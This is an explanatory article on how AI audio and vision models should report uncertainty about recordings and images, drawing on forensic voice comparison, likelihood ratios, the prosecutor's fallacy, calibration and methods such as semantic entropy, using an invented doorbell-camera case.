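# How AI Systems Should Report Uncertainty About Sensory Evidence to Human Decision Makers

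## What it means to report uncertain hearing or seeing

AI systems now answer questions about what recordings and pictures contain, and people act on the answers. Reporting uncertainty about this evidence means stating, along with the answer, how strongly the recording or picture supports it, in a form that the person acting on it can use. Forensic scientists have worked on this problem with human experts for decades, most intensively in voice comparison, and much of what they learned applies to AI systems.

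Suppose a doorbell camera records four seconds of a man's voice late at night, over wind and a passing lorry. There is a bang, and he leaves. The police have a clear interview recording of a suspect. An investigator gives both recordings to an audio-language model (a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech) and asks whether the voice at the door is the suspect's. This case is invented, but Robson and McDougall, writing for barristers in *Counsel* magazine, list doorbells, voice memos and voicemail among the ways to capture a perpetrator's voice.

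The recording raises three questions: who is speaking, what he said, and what the bang was. A system can do well on one and badly on another. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Kimi-Audio, an open model, pairs of clips of read speech. It correctly judged whether a clip matched a given text in 89.6% of cases. It correctly judged whether the two clips had the same speaker in 62.1% of cases, where guessing would be right about half the time.

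How useful an answer is also depends on the decision maker, the person who acts on it. The investigator is deciding whether to spend the next week on this man, and can act on a weak lead because further inquiry may correct it. The same answer can mislead a juror who hears it a year later and has to decide whether to convict.

### Why a recording differs from a fact

When a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the reader can look it up. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) describes doubt about such facts as factual uncertainty and places it close to the kind that more data or better modelling can reduce. Perceptual uncertainty, doubt about what a signal contains, has a part that nothing can reduce. If wind covers a consonant in a recording, knowledge of the language can suggest what the consonant probably was, but it cannot recover the sound from the file. Language models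 are very good at such guesses, so Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, name over-reliance on language priors when the audio is weak or ambiguous as a risk specific to models that process audio.

Images raise the same problem. *CoMet* (2026) gives the example of a photograph with some small, badly lit bottles. The question "What letter is on the bottle?" has 26 possible answers, and many of them are consistent with the picture, while a question about the cat in the same picture has one plausible answer.

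Some recordings don't contain the information needed to answer a question. A doorbell camera in Tomball, Texas, recorded the killing of a woman in January 2019, but according to ABC News' *'Garage Sale Murder'* (2026), the shooter avoided being clearly visible, and police had still not solved the case after seven years. A good report on such a recording would not identify anyone. Models have tended to answer anyway. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tested audio models on questions where every listed answer was wrong or the sound could not supply the answer, such as the colour of a dog from its bark. Audio Flamingo 3 named the right animal in 77.5% of ordinary clips. When Kuan and Lee replaced the right animal in the list with "None of the above", the model chose that option in 0.7% of the cases it had previously got right.

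Part of that collapse is an artefact of where the correct option appears in the list. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) moved the correct option through every position. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 19.7% when the correct option was fifth, where the benchmark puts "None of the above", and 54.5% across the other four positions, so even there it was wrong almost half the time. Explicitly telling models that they could reject all the options helped every model Kuan and Lee tried, which suggests that some of the failure comes from how people word the question.

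The reader can seldom check such a report, and listening to the recording is a poor way to try. Robson and McDougall describe a 2008 English case, *R v Flynn & St John*, in which police officers identified defendants' voices on covert recordings of very poor quality. The Court of Appeal wanted such evidence treated with "great caution and great care". Robson and McDougall also cite experiments in which false identifications were more likely when listeners heard the poor recording before a clear voice, which is the order a jury hears them in when the recording is played before the defendant testifies.

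*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that a perceptual error enters before any reasoning step, so a confidence estimate that examines only the reasoning can be high, and accurate about that reasoning, even when the premise is false. If the model mishears "I'll pay him" as "I'll get him", everything it then infers about motive may be logically sound but still useless.

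### The likelihood ratio

The investigator asked whether the voice is the suspect's. Many forensic statisticians hold that an expert should answer the narrower question of how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect is the speaker than if someone else is. This number is called the likelihood ratio. The resulting statement is "always relative", in the words of the University of Dundee's text on communicating uncertainty, because it compares one hypothesis with another. Voice experts have long disputed whether a report should say more than this.

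The ratio depends both on how similar the two voices are and on how common their shared features are among other speakers. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, show this with simulated data for a single measurement, the average pitch of a voice. The questioned voice averages 99 Hz. They fit one bell curve to many recordings of the known speaker and another to recordings of many other men. At 99 Hz, the height of the curve is 0.0279 for the known speaker and 0.0089 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 3.1. If they raise the average pitch of the other men by 10 Hz, 99 Hz becomes rarer among them and the ratio rises to 6.68, though the two voices are no more alike than before. Real systems use many measurements at once, but the division is the same. Somebody also has to choose which other men to compare against, and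 if the group is badly chosen, the ratio doesn't answer the question being asked.

What the decision maker should do with the ratio follows from Bayes' rule, which in odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the speaker before anyone considers the voice evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

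The same recording, with the same likelihood ratio of 100, can lead to very different probabilities that the suspect is the speaker, depending on the other evidence. If other evidence has narrowed the speaker to the suspect or one other man, equally likely, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The posterior odds are then 100 to 1, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. If the police have no other evidence, and any of 1,000 other men in the town is as likely as the suspect to have been at the door, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The posterior odds are then 1 to 10, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

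The second result seems less strange if we count the people who fit the evidence. If the evidence is certain to look like this when the suspect is speaking, and looks like this for one in 100 other men, then about ten of the 1,000 others would fit as well as he does, making him one of about eleven possible speakers.

The prosecutor's fallacy is reading a likelihood ratio as the odds that a hypothesis is true. A listener commits it by hearing that the evidence is "100 times more probable" if the suspect was at the door than if not, and concluding that the odds are 100 to 1 that the suspect was there. Thompson and Schumann named the fallacy in 1987. Cuellar (2025) observes in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* that it amounts to assuming prior odds of 1 to 1 without noticing. Her example, adapted from a real murder case, concerns a zipper pull tab in a defendant's yard that was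 consistent with the victim's jacket. The likelihood ratio was 101, but the posterior odds that the tab came from that jacket were only about one in five million, because a shop had ordered five million such zippers for the state. Cuellar had to guess how many non-matching tabs existed, but the guess does not affect the posterior odds. It changes the likelihood ratio and the prior odds in opposite directions, so it cancels when they are multiplied.

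Software can make the same error for the reader. A model that outputs "99% likely to be the same speaker" has given a posterior probability, which depends on prior odds that nobody in the case chose. The term "log-likelihood ratio" can add to the confusion. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" after processing two clips. The score is sensible for ranking pairs, but it measures the model's odds on its own answer, not the forensic ratio of the same name.

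### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can fail on calibration, which is how well it agrees with what turns out to be true, or on discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. It can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the 30 errors. Model B gives 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one. A reader who took those figures literally would expect about two errors instead of 30, but the figures separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Researchers often measure this separation, called discrimination, by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model A scores 0.5, which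 is chance, and Model B scores 1.

Real models can behave much like Model A. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to state its confidence on a set of visual reasoning questions. It answered 92% of them correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points on average. But its AUROC was 0.517, which means its confidence scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who saw only the calibration figure would think the scores could identify the model's errors.

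A developer who tests Model B on cases with known answers can relabel its figures, so that 95% becomes something near zero. Model A needs a different remedy, because it gives every answer the same figure and relabelling would not change that.

Calibration also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Ren and colleagues built their main speaker tests from equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, which is a common and convenient design. If a confidence of 99% proved accurate on such a set, it would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 99. For the suspect who is one man among 1,001, that ratio would give a probability of about 9% that he is the speaker.

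### How a model turns sound into an answer

In early systems, a speech recogniser produced a transcript and a language model answered from it. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that this passed transcription errors on to the language model and lost the non-verbal cues. Such a system could not have answered the investigator, because a transcript does not preserve the sound of a voice.

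*StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-part design as central to the field. An encoder turns the waveform into a series of numerical vectors, and the widely used Whisper encoders produce 50 of these a second. A small network, called the projector or adapter, then merges neighbouring vectors and maps them into the space that the language model uses for words. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) gives the resulting rate as 6.25 to 12.5 vectors a second, so the four seconds at the door become 25 to 50 vectors. The language model processes these together with the words of the question and generates a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability given everything before it. No step compares the voice with a sample of other men's voices. The model answers "yes" because that is a probable continuation, and the sound is only one of the things that make it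 probable.

Sound contributes to models' answers to varying degrees. When Grace and Wang removed the audio from multiple-choice tests and left the question and options, average accuracy across four models fell by 17.8 percentage points from 57.7%, so the models still got about 40% right. A model may also fail to use acoustic detail that reaches it. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, built small audio-language models and trained simple classifiers on their internal states. On one musical task, the classifier was right up to 97% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 14% of the time. Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters recovered 30 to 42 points on average across the tasks, so at least in these models, the acoustic information survived but the last step failed to use it. A wrong or hesitant answer is therefore weak evidence that the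 recording was unclear.

Off-the-shelf models have done badly on the investigator's question. Thebaud and colleagues gave six of them pairs of clips from celebrity interviews and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 that the speaker was the same. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones; chance is 50%. The models had error rates between about 22% and 48%, compared with under 1% for a dedicated speaker-recognition system. Ren and colleagues found that three open models did only slightly better than guessing when the recordings came from different devices and when the clips were shorter than two seconds, which roughly matches the doorbell case.

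These results come from particular older models, and training changes them substantially. After fine-tuning on speaker pairs, Kimi-Audio reached 80.9% on the shortest clips, slightly better than the dedicated system. But *SpeakerLLM* (2026), which presents a model specialised for speakers, still lists noisy and far-field recordings, and a link to calibrated scores, as future work.

### The forensic precedent and its limits

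Forensic voice comparison (called forensic speaker recognition in the standard guide published by NIST, the US standards agency) deals with the same material: a few seconds of speech, a distant microphone, background noise, compression, and a reference recording made under quite different conditions. Morrison and Enzinger explain that such mismatches can make one speaker sound like two or hide real differences between speakers. In the 1960s and 1970s, some advocates of comparing spectrograms (pictures of sound) claimed near-perfect accuracy for the "voiceprint" without the tests to support it, and the word fell into disrepute. The long debate since then has produced a defined quantity to state and methods for testing whether a system states it correctly, both of which are useful to anyone designing an AI report.

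The comparison fails in two places, the first of which is cross-examination. Counsel can ask an expert which men made up the comparison group and whether the tests used recordings as bad as this one, and the expert is accountable for the answers. Courts expect software to be explained too. In *R v Slade* (2015), as Robson and McDougall recount, the Court of Appeal was unpersuaded by a speaker-recognition program partly because nobody had sufficiently explained how it worked. People can also question a language model, but its reply is just more generated text. When Grace and Wang asked models whether the audio supported their own answers, the replies separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of .596 on multiple-choice questions and .549 on open ones.

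The other is volume. Forensic voice comparison is a small field. The two surveys that Morrison and Enzinger cite drew on 35 practitioners and 44 law-enforcement agencies. Recognition software, however, is going into household goods. Hall (2026) reported on one such feature in June, in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*. More comparisons produce more errors, even when a system works as it should. If likelihood ratios are well calibrated, at most one different-speaker comparison in 100 will produce a ratio of 100 or more wrongly favouring a match. An expert who makes 50 such comparisons a year would get that result at most once in two years, and a colleague might catch it, while a service that makes a million could get it 10,000 times.

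## Deciding whether to report the evidence or the conclusion

People who ask for a voice comparison usually want to know whether the suspect is the speaker. An expert can answer that question directly, or report only how strongly the recordings support a match and leave the conclusion to whoever has the rest of the evidence. Forensic phoneticians in Britain argued over this choice for about a decade, and anyone who designs an AI report faces the same choice.

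### The statements available to an expert

Until the late 1980s, British phoneticians mostly reported that the speaker was, or was not, the suspect, as French (2017) recalls in *A Developmental History of Forensic Speaker Comparison in the UK*. One of them, John Baldwin, would call this "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard a criminal jury has to apply. Morrison and Enzinger explain that an identification amounts to a probability of 100%, or infinite odds, which no alibi can lower. An expert who makes one is therefore claiming to be infallible, and that the rest of the case doesn't matter.

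Around 1990, most of these experts changed to scales of probability. The scale that French used ran from "rather more likely than not" through "highly probable" to "satisfied" that the speakers were the same, with matching steps for the conclusion that they were different. An expert could now admit doubt, but each step was still a posterior probability that depended on assumed prior odds.

Two other kinds of statement came later. The table shows an example of each of the four kinds and what an expert needs, besides the two recordings, to justify a statement of that kind.

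| Statement | Example | What else the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification or exclusion | "The speaker is the suspect." | Evidence that nothing else in the case could outweigh |
| Probability | "It is highly probable that the speaker is the suspect." | Prior odds, and knowledge of how common the shared features are |
| Two-stage (the "UK framework") | "The samples are consistent with one speaker, and the shared features are highly distinctive." | Knowledge of how common the shared features are |
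| Likelihood ratio | "The evidence is 100 times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if another local man is." | Knowledge of how much one speaker varies and how common the features are |

All four approaches have stayed in use. Morrison and Enzinger report that, of 35 practitioners in a survey published in 2011, 14 gave probabilities, 11 used the two-stage framework and seven gave likelihood ratios. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey, half of the 44 law-enforcement agencies that could do speaker recognition gave identifications or exclusions.

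### The British dispute

The two-stage framework came out of *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), in which the Court of Appeal ruled that the prosecution had presented DNA findings in a way that gave them too much weight. French and Harrison (2007), in *Position Statement concerning use of impressionistic likelihood terms in forensic speaker comparison*, wrote that the probability scales for voices had the same fault, the prosecutor's fallacy. If only four other men who could have made the recording shared the suspect's rare features, an expert using the old scale would have called a match "highly probable", although the voice evidence alone gives a 20% probability that the suspect was the speaker.

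Under the Position Statement, the expert first decided whether the recordings were consistent with a single speaker. If they were, the expert rated how distinctive the shared features were on a five-level scale, from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". The court then decided who the speaker was. French and Harrison described the new framework as conceptually identical to the way experts now presented DNA evidence. They sent the statement to all practising forensic speech scientists in the UK and to interested academics, and all but one signed it.

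That comparison with DNA is the weak point. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (Morrison, 2022) describes a DNA profile from one person as "invariant and discrete". A yes-or-no answer about whether two profiles match therefore loses little. A voice, however, changes from one recording to the next. An analyst who treats average pitches as consistent only if they are within 10 Hz of each other will accept a difference of 9.9 Hz and reject one of 10.1 Hz, though the two are almost the same as evidence. French attributes this "cliff edge" objection to *A response to the UK Position Statement on forensic speaker comparison* (Rose and Morrison, 2009).

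The word "consistent" also covers evidence of different strengths. In Morrison and Enzinger's simulated pitch data, moving the known speaker's average away from the questioned recording lowers the likelihood ratio from 3.12 to 0.99, which is effectively no support. An analyst could call the voices consistent in both cases. Morrison and Enzinger add that nobody can say how far "consistent and highly distinctive" should change a juror's mind, because the two ratings share no scale and there is no rule for combining them with other evidence. They also note that an analyst who found the samples inconsistent could then state a degree of confidence that the speakers were different. That is a posterior probability, so the framework removed the fallacy only for samples judged consistent.

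Rose and Morrison wanted experts to use the likelihood ratio, which they called "logically and legally correct" (quoted in Hughes, 2011, *The effect of variability on the outcome of likelihood ratios*). In their reply, *The UK position statement on forensic speaker comparison*, French, Nolan and colleagues (2010) held that analysts had to judge distinctiveness informally, from experience and general linguistic knowledge.

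There are strong practical reasons not to put a number on the likelihood ratio, but an analyst can still report it in words. Nobody has counted how many speakers pronounce /s/ with the tongue drawn back or habitually tense the larynx, let alone how many do both. French adds that such features differ by region, class and ethnic group and change over time, so any count would soon be out of date. But an analyst who can judge that some features are highly distinctive has already roughly estimated how probable they would be from another speaker. The same analyst can estimate how probable they would be from the suspect and compare the two.

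British practitioners eventually did this. In January 2015, French's laboratory began reporting likelihood ratios on a verbal scale, and other UK phoneticians followed. French says the laboratory changed because the yes-or-no first step had left no room to say how similar the voices were. Rose and Morrison had raised a similar objection six years earlier.

The critics won the argument about logic, but not the one about where the estimates should come from. French expects that experts who work by listening and acoustic measurement will never give fully numerical conclusions. French also cites research in which experienced experts disagreed about how common particular features are. Morrison thinks that ratios assigned by judgement, without calibration or testing, may hold back the adoption of better methods. By 2023 the dispute had moved to how to validate human experts. *Realistic solutions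 for practising forensic scientists* (2023) objects that Morrison would accept only one way of doing it. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape*, a US guide, still lists the two-stage framework among those in current use.

### *R v T* and the courts' distrust of ratios

Courts have been wary of the reasoning that makes a likelihood ratio useful. In *Doheny and Adams*, the Court of Appeal endorsed an earlier warning that Bayes' theorem would plunge a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory". Freckelton, Gill and Nijboer (2012) quote this warning as typical of judges in several countries. Their statement, *Forensic Statistics and Justice*, followed a workshop of lawyers and scientists in Leiden.

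In *R v T* (2010), an expert calculated a likelihood ratio for a footwear mark and then reported the result in words. Freckelton and colleagues say the expert had good reasons for this, such as avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy, but that it was part of what troubled the Court of Appeal. The Court held that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical basis.

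Statisticians objected that the Court had treated two proposals as one. In the first, an expert reports a likelihood ratio, which describes one piece of evidence, and jurors can weigh it however they like. The second asks jurors to combine all the evidence using Bayes' rule, which demands much more of them. Freckelton and colleagues call the difference "enormous", though they admit that statisticians' own language often obscures it.

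*How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?* (Thompson, 2018) sets out a further objection, that the ban does not get rid of the estimates. An examiner who says that two marks probably have the same source must have some idea of how probable the observations would be if they did and if they did not. An examiner who cannot judge those probabilities has no basis for any conclusion, and stating them lets opposing counsel challenge them.

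The Court's concern about the quality of the numbers was still reasonable. Michael Risinger, a legal scholar whom Thompson cites, calls ratios based only on judgement "numbers from nowhere", and Freckelton and colleagues accept that a ratio can rest on extremely soft assumptions. Requiring the expert to show where the figures came from would have dealt with this problem better than forbidding them. AI systems should have to show where their figures come from too. Anyone can prompt a language model to write "likelihood ratio: 250", and such figures are also numbers from nowhere until somebody has tested them against cases with known answers.

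### Whose ratio is it?

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer of NIST make the more basic objection that Bayesian decision theory does not support a juror multiplying their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs, so the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds all belong to that person.

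The swap matters because the lower half of the ratio is an average over everyone else who might have spoken:

likelihood ratio = p(E | suspect) ÷ [w₁ × p(E | man 1) + w₂ × p(E | man 2) + …]

Here p(E | man 1) is the probability of the voice evidence if man 1 was the speaker. The weight w₁ is the probability that man 1 was the speaker if the suspect was not, and the weights add up to 1. Different people can reasonably choose different weights.

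Suppose the probability of the evidence is 100% if the suspect is the speaker and 1% if the speaker is an unrelated local man. An expert who considers only unrelated men reports a likelihood ratio of 100. A juror has heard that the suspect has a brother who sounds like him, for whom the probability is 50%. The juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the brother was the speaker if the suspect wasn't. The probability of the evidence if the suspect wasn't the speaker is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.108, so the juror's ratio is about 9. Both calculated correctly, but the juror included the brother as a possible speaker and the expert didn't.

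Experts and jurors may also disagree about the probabilities themselves, because these depend on a statistical model and several models may fit the data reasonably well. Lund and Iyer would keep the likelihood ratio, but they propose that experts lay out sets of assumptions, from strict to loose, and show the range of ratios that each set allows.

Defenders of the ratio can answer part of this. *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence* (Hughes and Rhodes, 2018) describes a ratio as "the answer to a specific question". If the report states the question, the reader can see whether it is the right one. The expert in the example could report a ratio of 100 against an unrelated local man and a ratio of 2 against the brother, and the juror could then decide how seriously to take the brother. It is harder to leave the choice of statistical model to jurors, because few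 could make it. Testing the whole method on known cases gives them some protection, but Lund and Iyer point out that somebody has to choose the test cases too.

Critics of likelihood ratios are right that logic does not oblige a juror to adopt an expert's number. But their objection applies even more strongly to the other kinds of statement. An expert who says "highly probable" has combined a personal ratio with personal prior odds, and the juror can't separate them. A report should therefore state the comparison group and show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable choices. Software can easily hide such choices. French reports that in *R v Slade* (2015) the Court objected, among other things, that the speaker-recognition program had automatically picked a small set of comparison speakers, with no guarantee that they represented the wider population.

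### The prior inside "90% same speaker"

Morrison and Enzinger observe that human experts who state a posterior probability must either base their prior on the other evidence or pick one arbitrarily. When trained software reports "90% same speaker", the developer has usually picked the prior by deciding what proportion of the training pairs should be matches.

Suppose half the pairs were matches, and the model is well calibrated on that mix. Dividing out the training odds gives the ratio:

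likelihood ratio = odds implied by the model's output ÷ odds of a match in the training set

The output implies odds of 9 to 1 and the training odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the suspect is one of 100 equally likely candidates, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives posterior odds of 1 to 11, so the probability that the suspect is the speaker is 1/12, or about 8%.

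The same "90%" has a different meaning if the developer chose a different mix.

| Matches in the training set | Ratio implied by "90%" | Probability if the suspect is one of 2 candidates | Probability if the suspect is one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 8% |
| 10% | 81 | 99% | 45% |
| 1% | 891 | 99.9% | 90% |

The stated figure is correct only when the training mix equals the prior probability in the case. A reader who doesn't know the mix cannot tell which row applies, and few investigators would think to ask.

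The arithmetic is the same for other sounds. If a model trained on equal numbers of gunshots and backfiring cars outputs "90% gunshot", the ratio is again 9. On a street where one in 1,000 such bangs is a gunshot, the probability that this one is a gunshot is just under 1%.

This conversion works only if the model's output has been fitted to a known mix of cases. When a general audio-language model writes "I am 90% confident", there is no known mix to divide out, so its developer or user has to run it on pairs with known answers instead. If it writes "90%" for 30% of the same-speaker pairs and 10% of the different-speaker pairs, that answer supports a match by a ratio of 3, regardless of the stated confidence. The same method works for a model that answers only "yes" or "no". If it answers "yes" for 80% of matches and 20% of non-matches, a "yes" supports a match by a ratio of 4.

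### When the model has received the case file

Investigators may well upload the whole case file along with the recordings. The file might show that the suspect's phone was near the house that night, and a model that takes this into account may give a better answer about who was at the door. But if the investigator, who also knows about the phone, treats the model's answer as evidence from the voice alone, they will count the phone evidence twice.

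Suppose the voice evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, the phone evidence has a ratio of 10, and the two are independent. With 100 equally likely candidates, the correct posterior odds are 9 × 10 ÷ 99, a probability of about 48%. If the model has already included the phone evidence and reports a ratio of 90 for the voice, an investigator who multiplies by 10 again, which looks reasonable, counts the phone evidence twice and gets a probability of about 90%.

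Morrison and Enzinger give this danger of double counting as a reason for keeping the other evidence from human experts. They also mention the separate problem of bias, since knowing about the phone may change how similar the voices seem. Double counting would remain even if the model were completely unbiased. The investigator can't correct for it afterwards, because a single figure doesn't show how much the phone evidence contributed.

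Some background information should not be withheld, because it belongs in the ratio. Morrison gives a usable test for what biases people: information that makes a hypothesis seem more or less likely without affecting how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. If the suspect had a heavy cold that night, we would expect the recording to sound different from his interview, so the comparison should take the cold into account. The position of his phone should be left out because it doesn't affect how his voice would sound.

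A system can compare the voices in a fresh session that contains only the recordings, the hypotheses and facts about how the recordings were made. If someone also wants an opinion on the whole case, the system can produce it separately and list the evidence it used. To test whether other case information affects the comparison, a developer can run the same pair of recordings with an incriminating case file, an exculpatory one and none. If the reported strength of the voice evidence changes, it reflects information from outside the recordings.

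A juror may also double-count facts that anyone can hear in the recording, such as the speaker's sex. Morrison and Enzinger imagine a crime on an island of 101 people, where the prior odds that the defendant is the speaker are 1 to 100. The speaker is plainly male, and the defendant and half of the other islanders are men, so a juror may already have moved the odds to 1 to 50. If the expert compares the voice only with other men and finds a likelihood ratio of 5, the posterior odds are 1 to 10. If the comparison group includes women, the ratio doubles to 10, because no woman could have produced that voice. A juror who has already allowed for the speaker's sex would then reach odds of 1 to 5, twice the correct odds.

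Accent is harder to deal with than sex. When a broad accent is obvious to the court and nobody disputes it, Morrison and Enzinger would use it to define the comparison group and leave the court to weigh it. Hughes and Rhodes reply that lay people are very bad at telling where an accent is from, so the expert should weigh the accent and, for simplicity, give one combined conclusion. The evidence they cite about lay listeners favours their view for most accents. With either approach, the expert has to state whether the ratio includes the accent, because comparing a voice with those of other men from the north-east of England can give a very different number from comparing it with those of other men in Britain.

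### Users who need a conclusion

The strongest argument against reporting only a ratio is how people use these reports. Hughes and Rhodes, drawing on casework in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, describe reports that arrive between six weeks and 18 months before a trial. Police officers and prosecutors use them to decide on charges, and suspects use them to decide whether to plead guilty. Many of these people receive the findings second-hand, with no expert to explain them. The defence offers a well-formed alternative hypothesis in fewer than 5% of cases, so the expert usually has to choose one. If a busy officer can't interpret a ratio, reporting it may be worse than giving a plain answer, because the officer will draw a conclusion anyway.

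Thompson finds that the formats lay people understand most easily are the hardest to justify. For a court, the case for the ratio is still stronger, because jurors have heard evidence that the expert has not, and combining it is their job. In an investigation, the user often needs a probability, and the system can calculate one if the user supplies the prior. A report to the investigator in the doorbell case might read: "The voice evidence is 9 times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if another local man is. If you had 100 equally likely candidates before this comparison, the probability that he is the speaker is now about 8%. If you had two, it is 90%."

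Giving both the ratio and the posterior spares readers arithmetic that people get wrong, though Morrison and Enzinger would call the extra sentences unnecessary because anyone who has the prior and the posterior can work out the ratio. It also protects later readers. An investigator's "90%" may stay in the file until trial, by which time there may be 50 other candidates instead of one, and a prosecutor who has the ratio can recalculate the probability.

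Even with a correct probability, the right decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A chance of 8% may justify checking a man's alibi but would not justify arresting him. Some tasks don't require a probability. An investigator who has recordings of 100 candidates, all equally likely before the comparison, and time to look into five can start with the five who have the highest likelihood ratios.

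Some systems have to act on their own, such as a lock that opens when it recognises the owner's voice. Nobody will weigh other evidence before the door opens, so the developer has to build in the decision by choosing a prior and a threshold. That decision is safe to use only for operating the lock. If the owner is later accused of having been at the door, the police would need the recording and a new comparison, because the log entry "voice recognised" is the kind of identification that British experts stopped making around 1990.

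## Measuring how unsure a model is about what it heard or saw

A developer can measure how unsure a model is about a recording by reading the probabilities from which the model chose its answer, asking the same question many times, asking the model how sure it is, or checking how the answer changes without the sound. Each method gives a score, which researchers usually judge by its AUROC, a measure of how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. Converting any of these scores into a likelihood ratio requires further testing on cases with known answers.

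Suppose the investigator asks what the bang at the door was and offers four options: (A) a gunshot, (B) a firework, (C) a car backfiring or (D) a slammed door.

### The probabilities behind an answer

A language model writes its reply in pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model is instructed to begin with the letter of its chosen option, the first token determines the answer, so the simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the most likely first token. For example, if "A" stands for a gunshot and has a probability of 70%, the model's confidence that it heard a gunshot is 70%.

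Entropy also takes account of how the remaining probability is spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. If "A" has 70% and "B" has the other 30%, the entropy is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If "A" has 70% and three other tokens have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94, because more explanations are still possible. An even split between four options gives 1.39, and complete certainty gives zero.

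Both measures take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. They work less well when the model answers in a sentence. Predictive entropy, an older measure for whole answers, is the average of −log p(answer) over several sampled answers, where p(answer) is the product of the answer's token probabilities. If a model writes ten tokens about a gunshot and each has a probability of 80%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 11%, even if every other sentence it might have written also mentions a gunshot. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but the result still mixes doubt about wording with doubt about the sound.

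### Repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The developer asks the question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. A second model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "a gunshot" and "someone fired a gun" count as one answer. The developer applies the entropy formula to the groups instead of the tokens. If the question is multiple choice, the developer can just count how often the model picks each letter, which gives discrete semantic entropy. The entropy is 0.80 if seven answers are "gunshot", two are "firework" and one is "slammed door", and zero if all ten agree.

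This method can only find errors when the model's answers vary. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings of people reading passages aloud, using 235 questions that the recordings did not answer. For 92% of these questions, all ten sampled answers received the same verdict, usually because the model made up the same answer each time. Semantic entropy was at about chance (AUROC 0.506) in predicting which questions the model would wrongly answer.

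A simple classifier that read the model's internal state before the model wrote anything did better, with an AUROC of 0.773. That figure is uncertain, because the model mostly declined to answer on only 25 of the 235 questions, and because it is the best result from 16 versions of the classifier. But it suggests that the model's internal state can contain a warning that repeating a question ten times misses.

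### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether the recording supports it. The score, often called P(True), comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("true") ÷ [p("true") + p("false")]

If "true" has a probability of 45% and "false" has 15%, the score is 75%.

Verbalised confidence is simpler still, because the model just writes "I am 90% sure" or "probably a gunshot". *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on medical images, calls it the most practical method for deployment because it needs no access to the model's internals, but adds that the numbers are poorly calibrated without further training. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that text models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by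 their token probabilities, so the stated figures left out uncertainty that was present in the probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

One explanation is that models represent how confident they say they are largely separately from whether they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in language models' internal states that tracked whether they were right and another that tracked their stated confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

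Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, found a similar gap for sound. They added noise, music and echo to speech and asked Qwen2-Audio whether it could transcribe each recording reliably. It usually predicted that it could, even when it then got many words wrong. A small classifier attached to the model's audio encoder was much better at sorting recordings into four grades of reliability. On unfamiliar voices and noises, the classifier's macro-F1, which weights the four grades equally, was 78%, compared with 66% for the average probability of the transcript's tokens.

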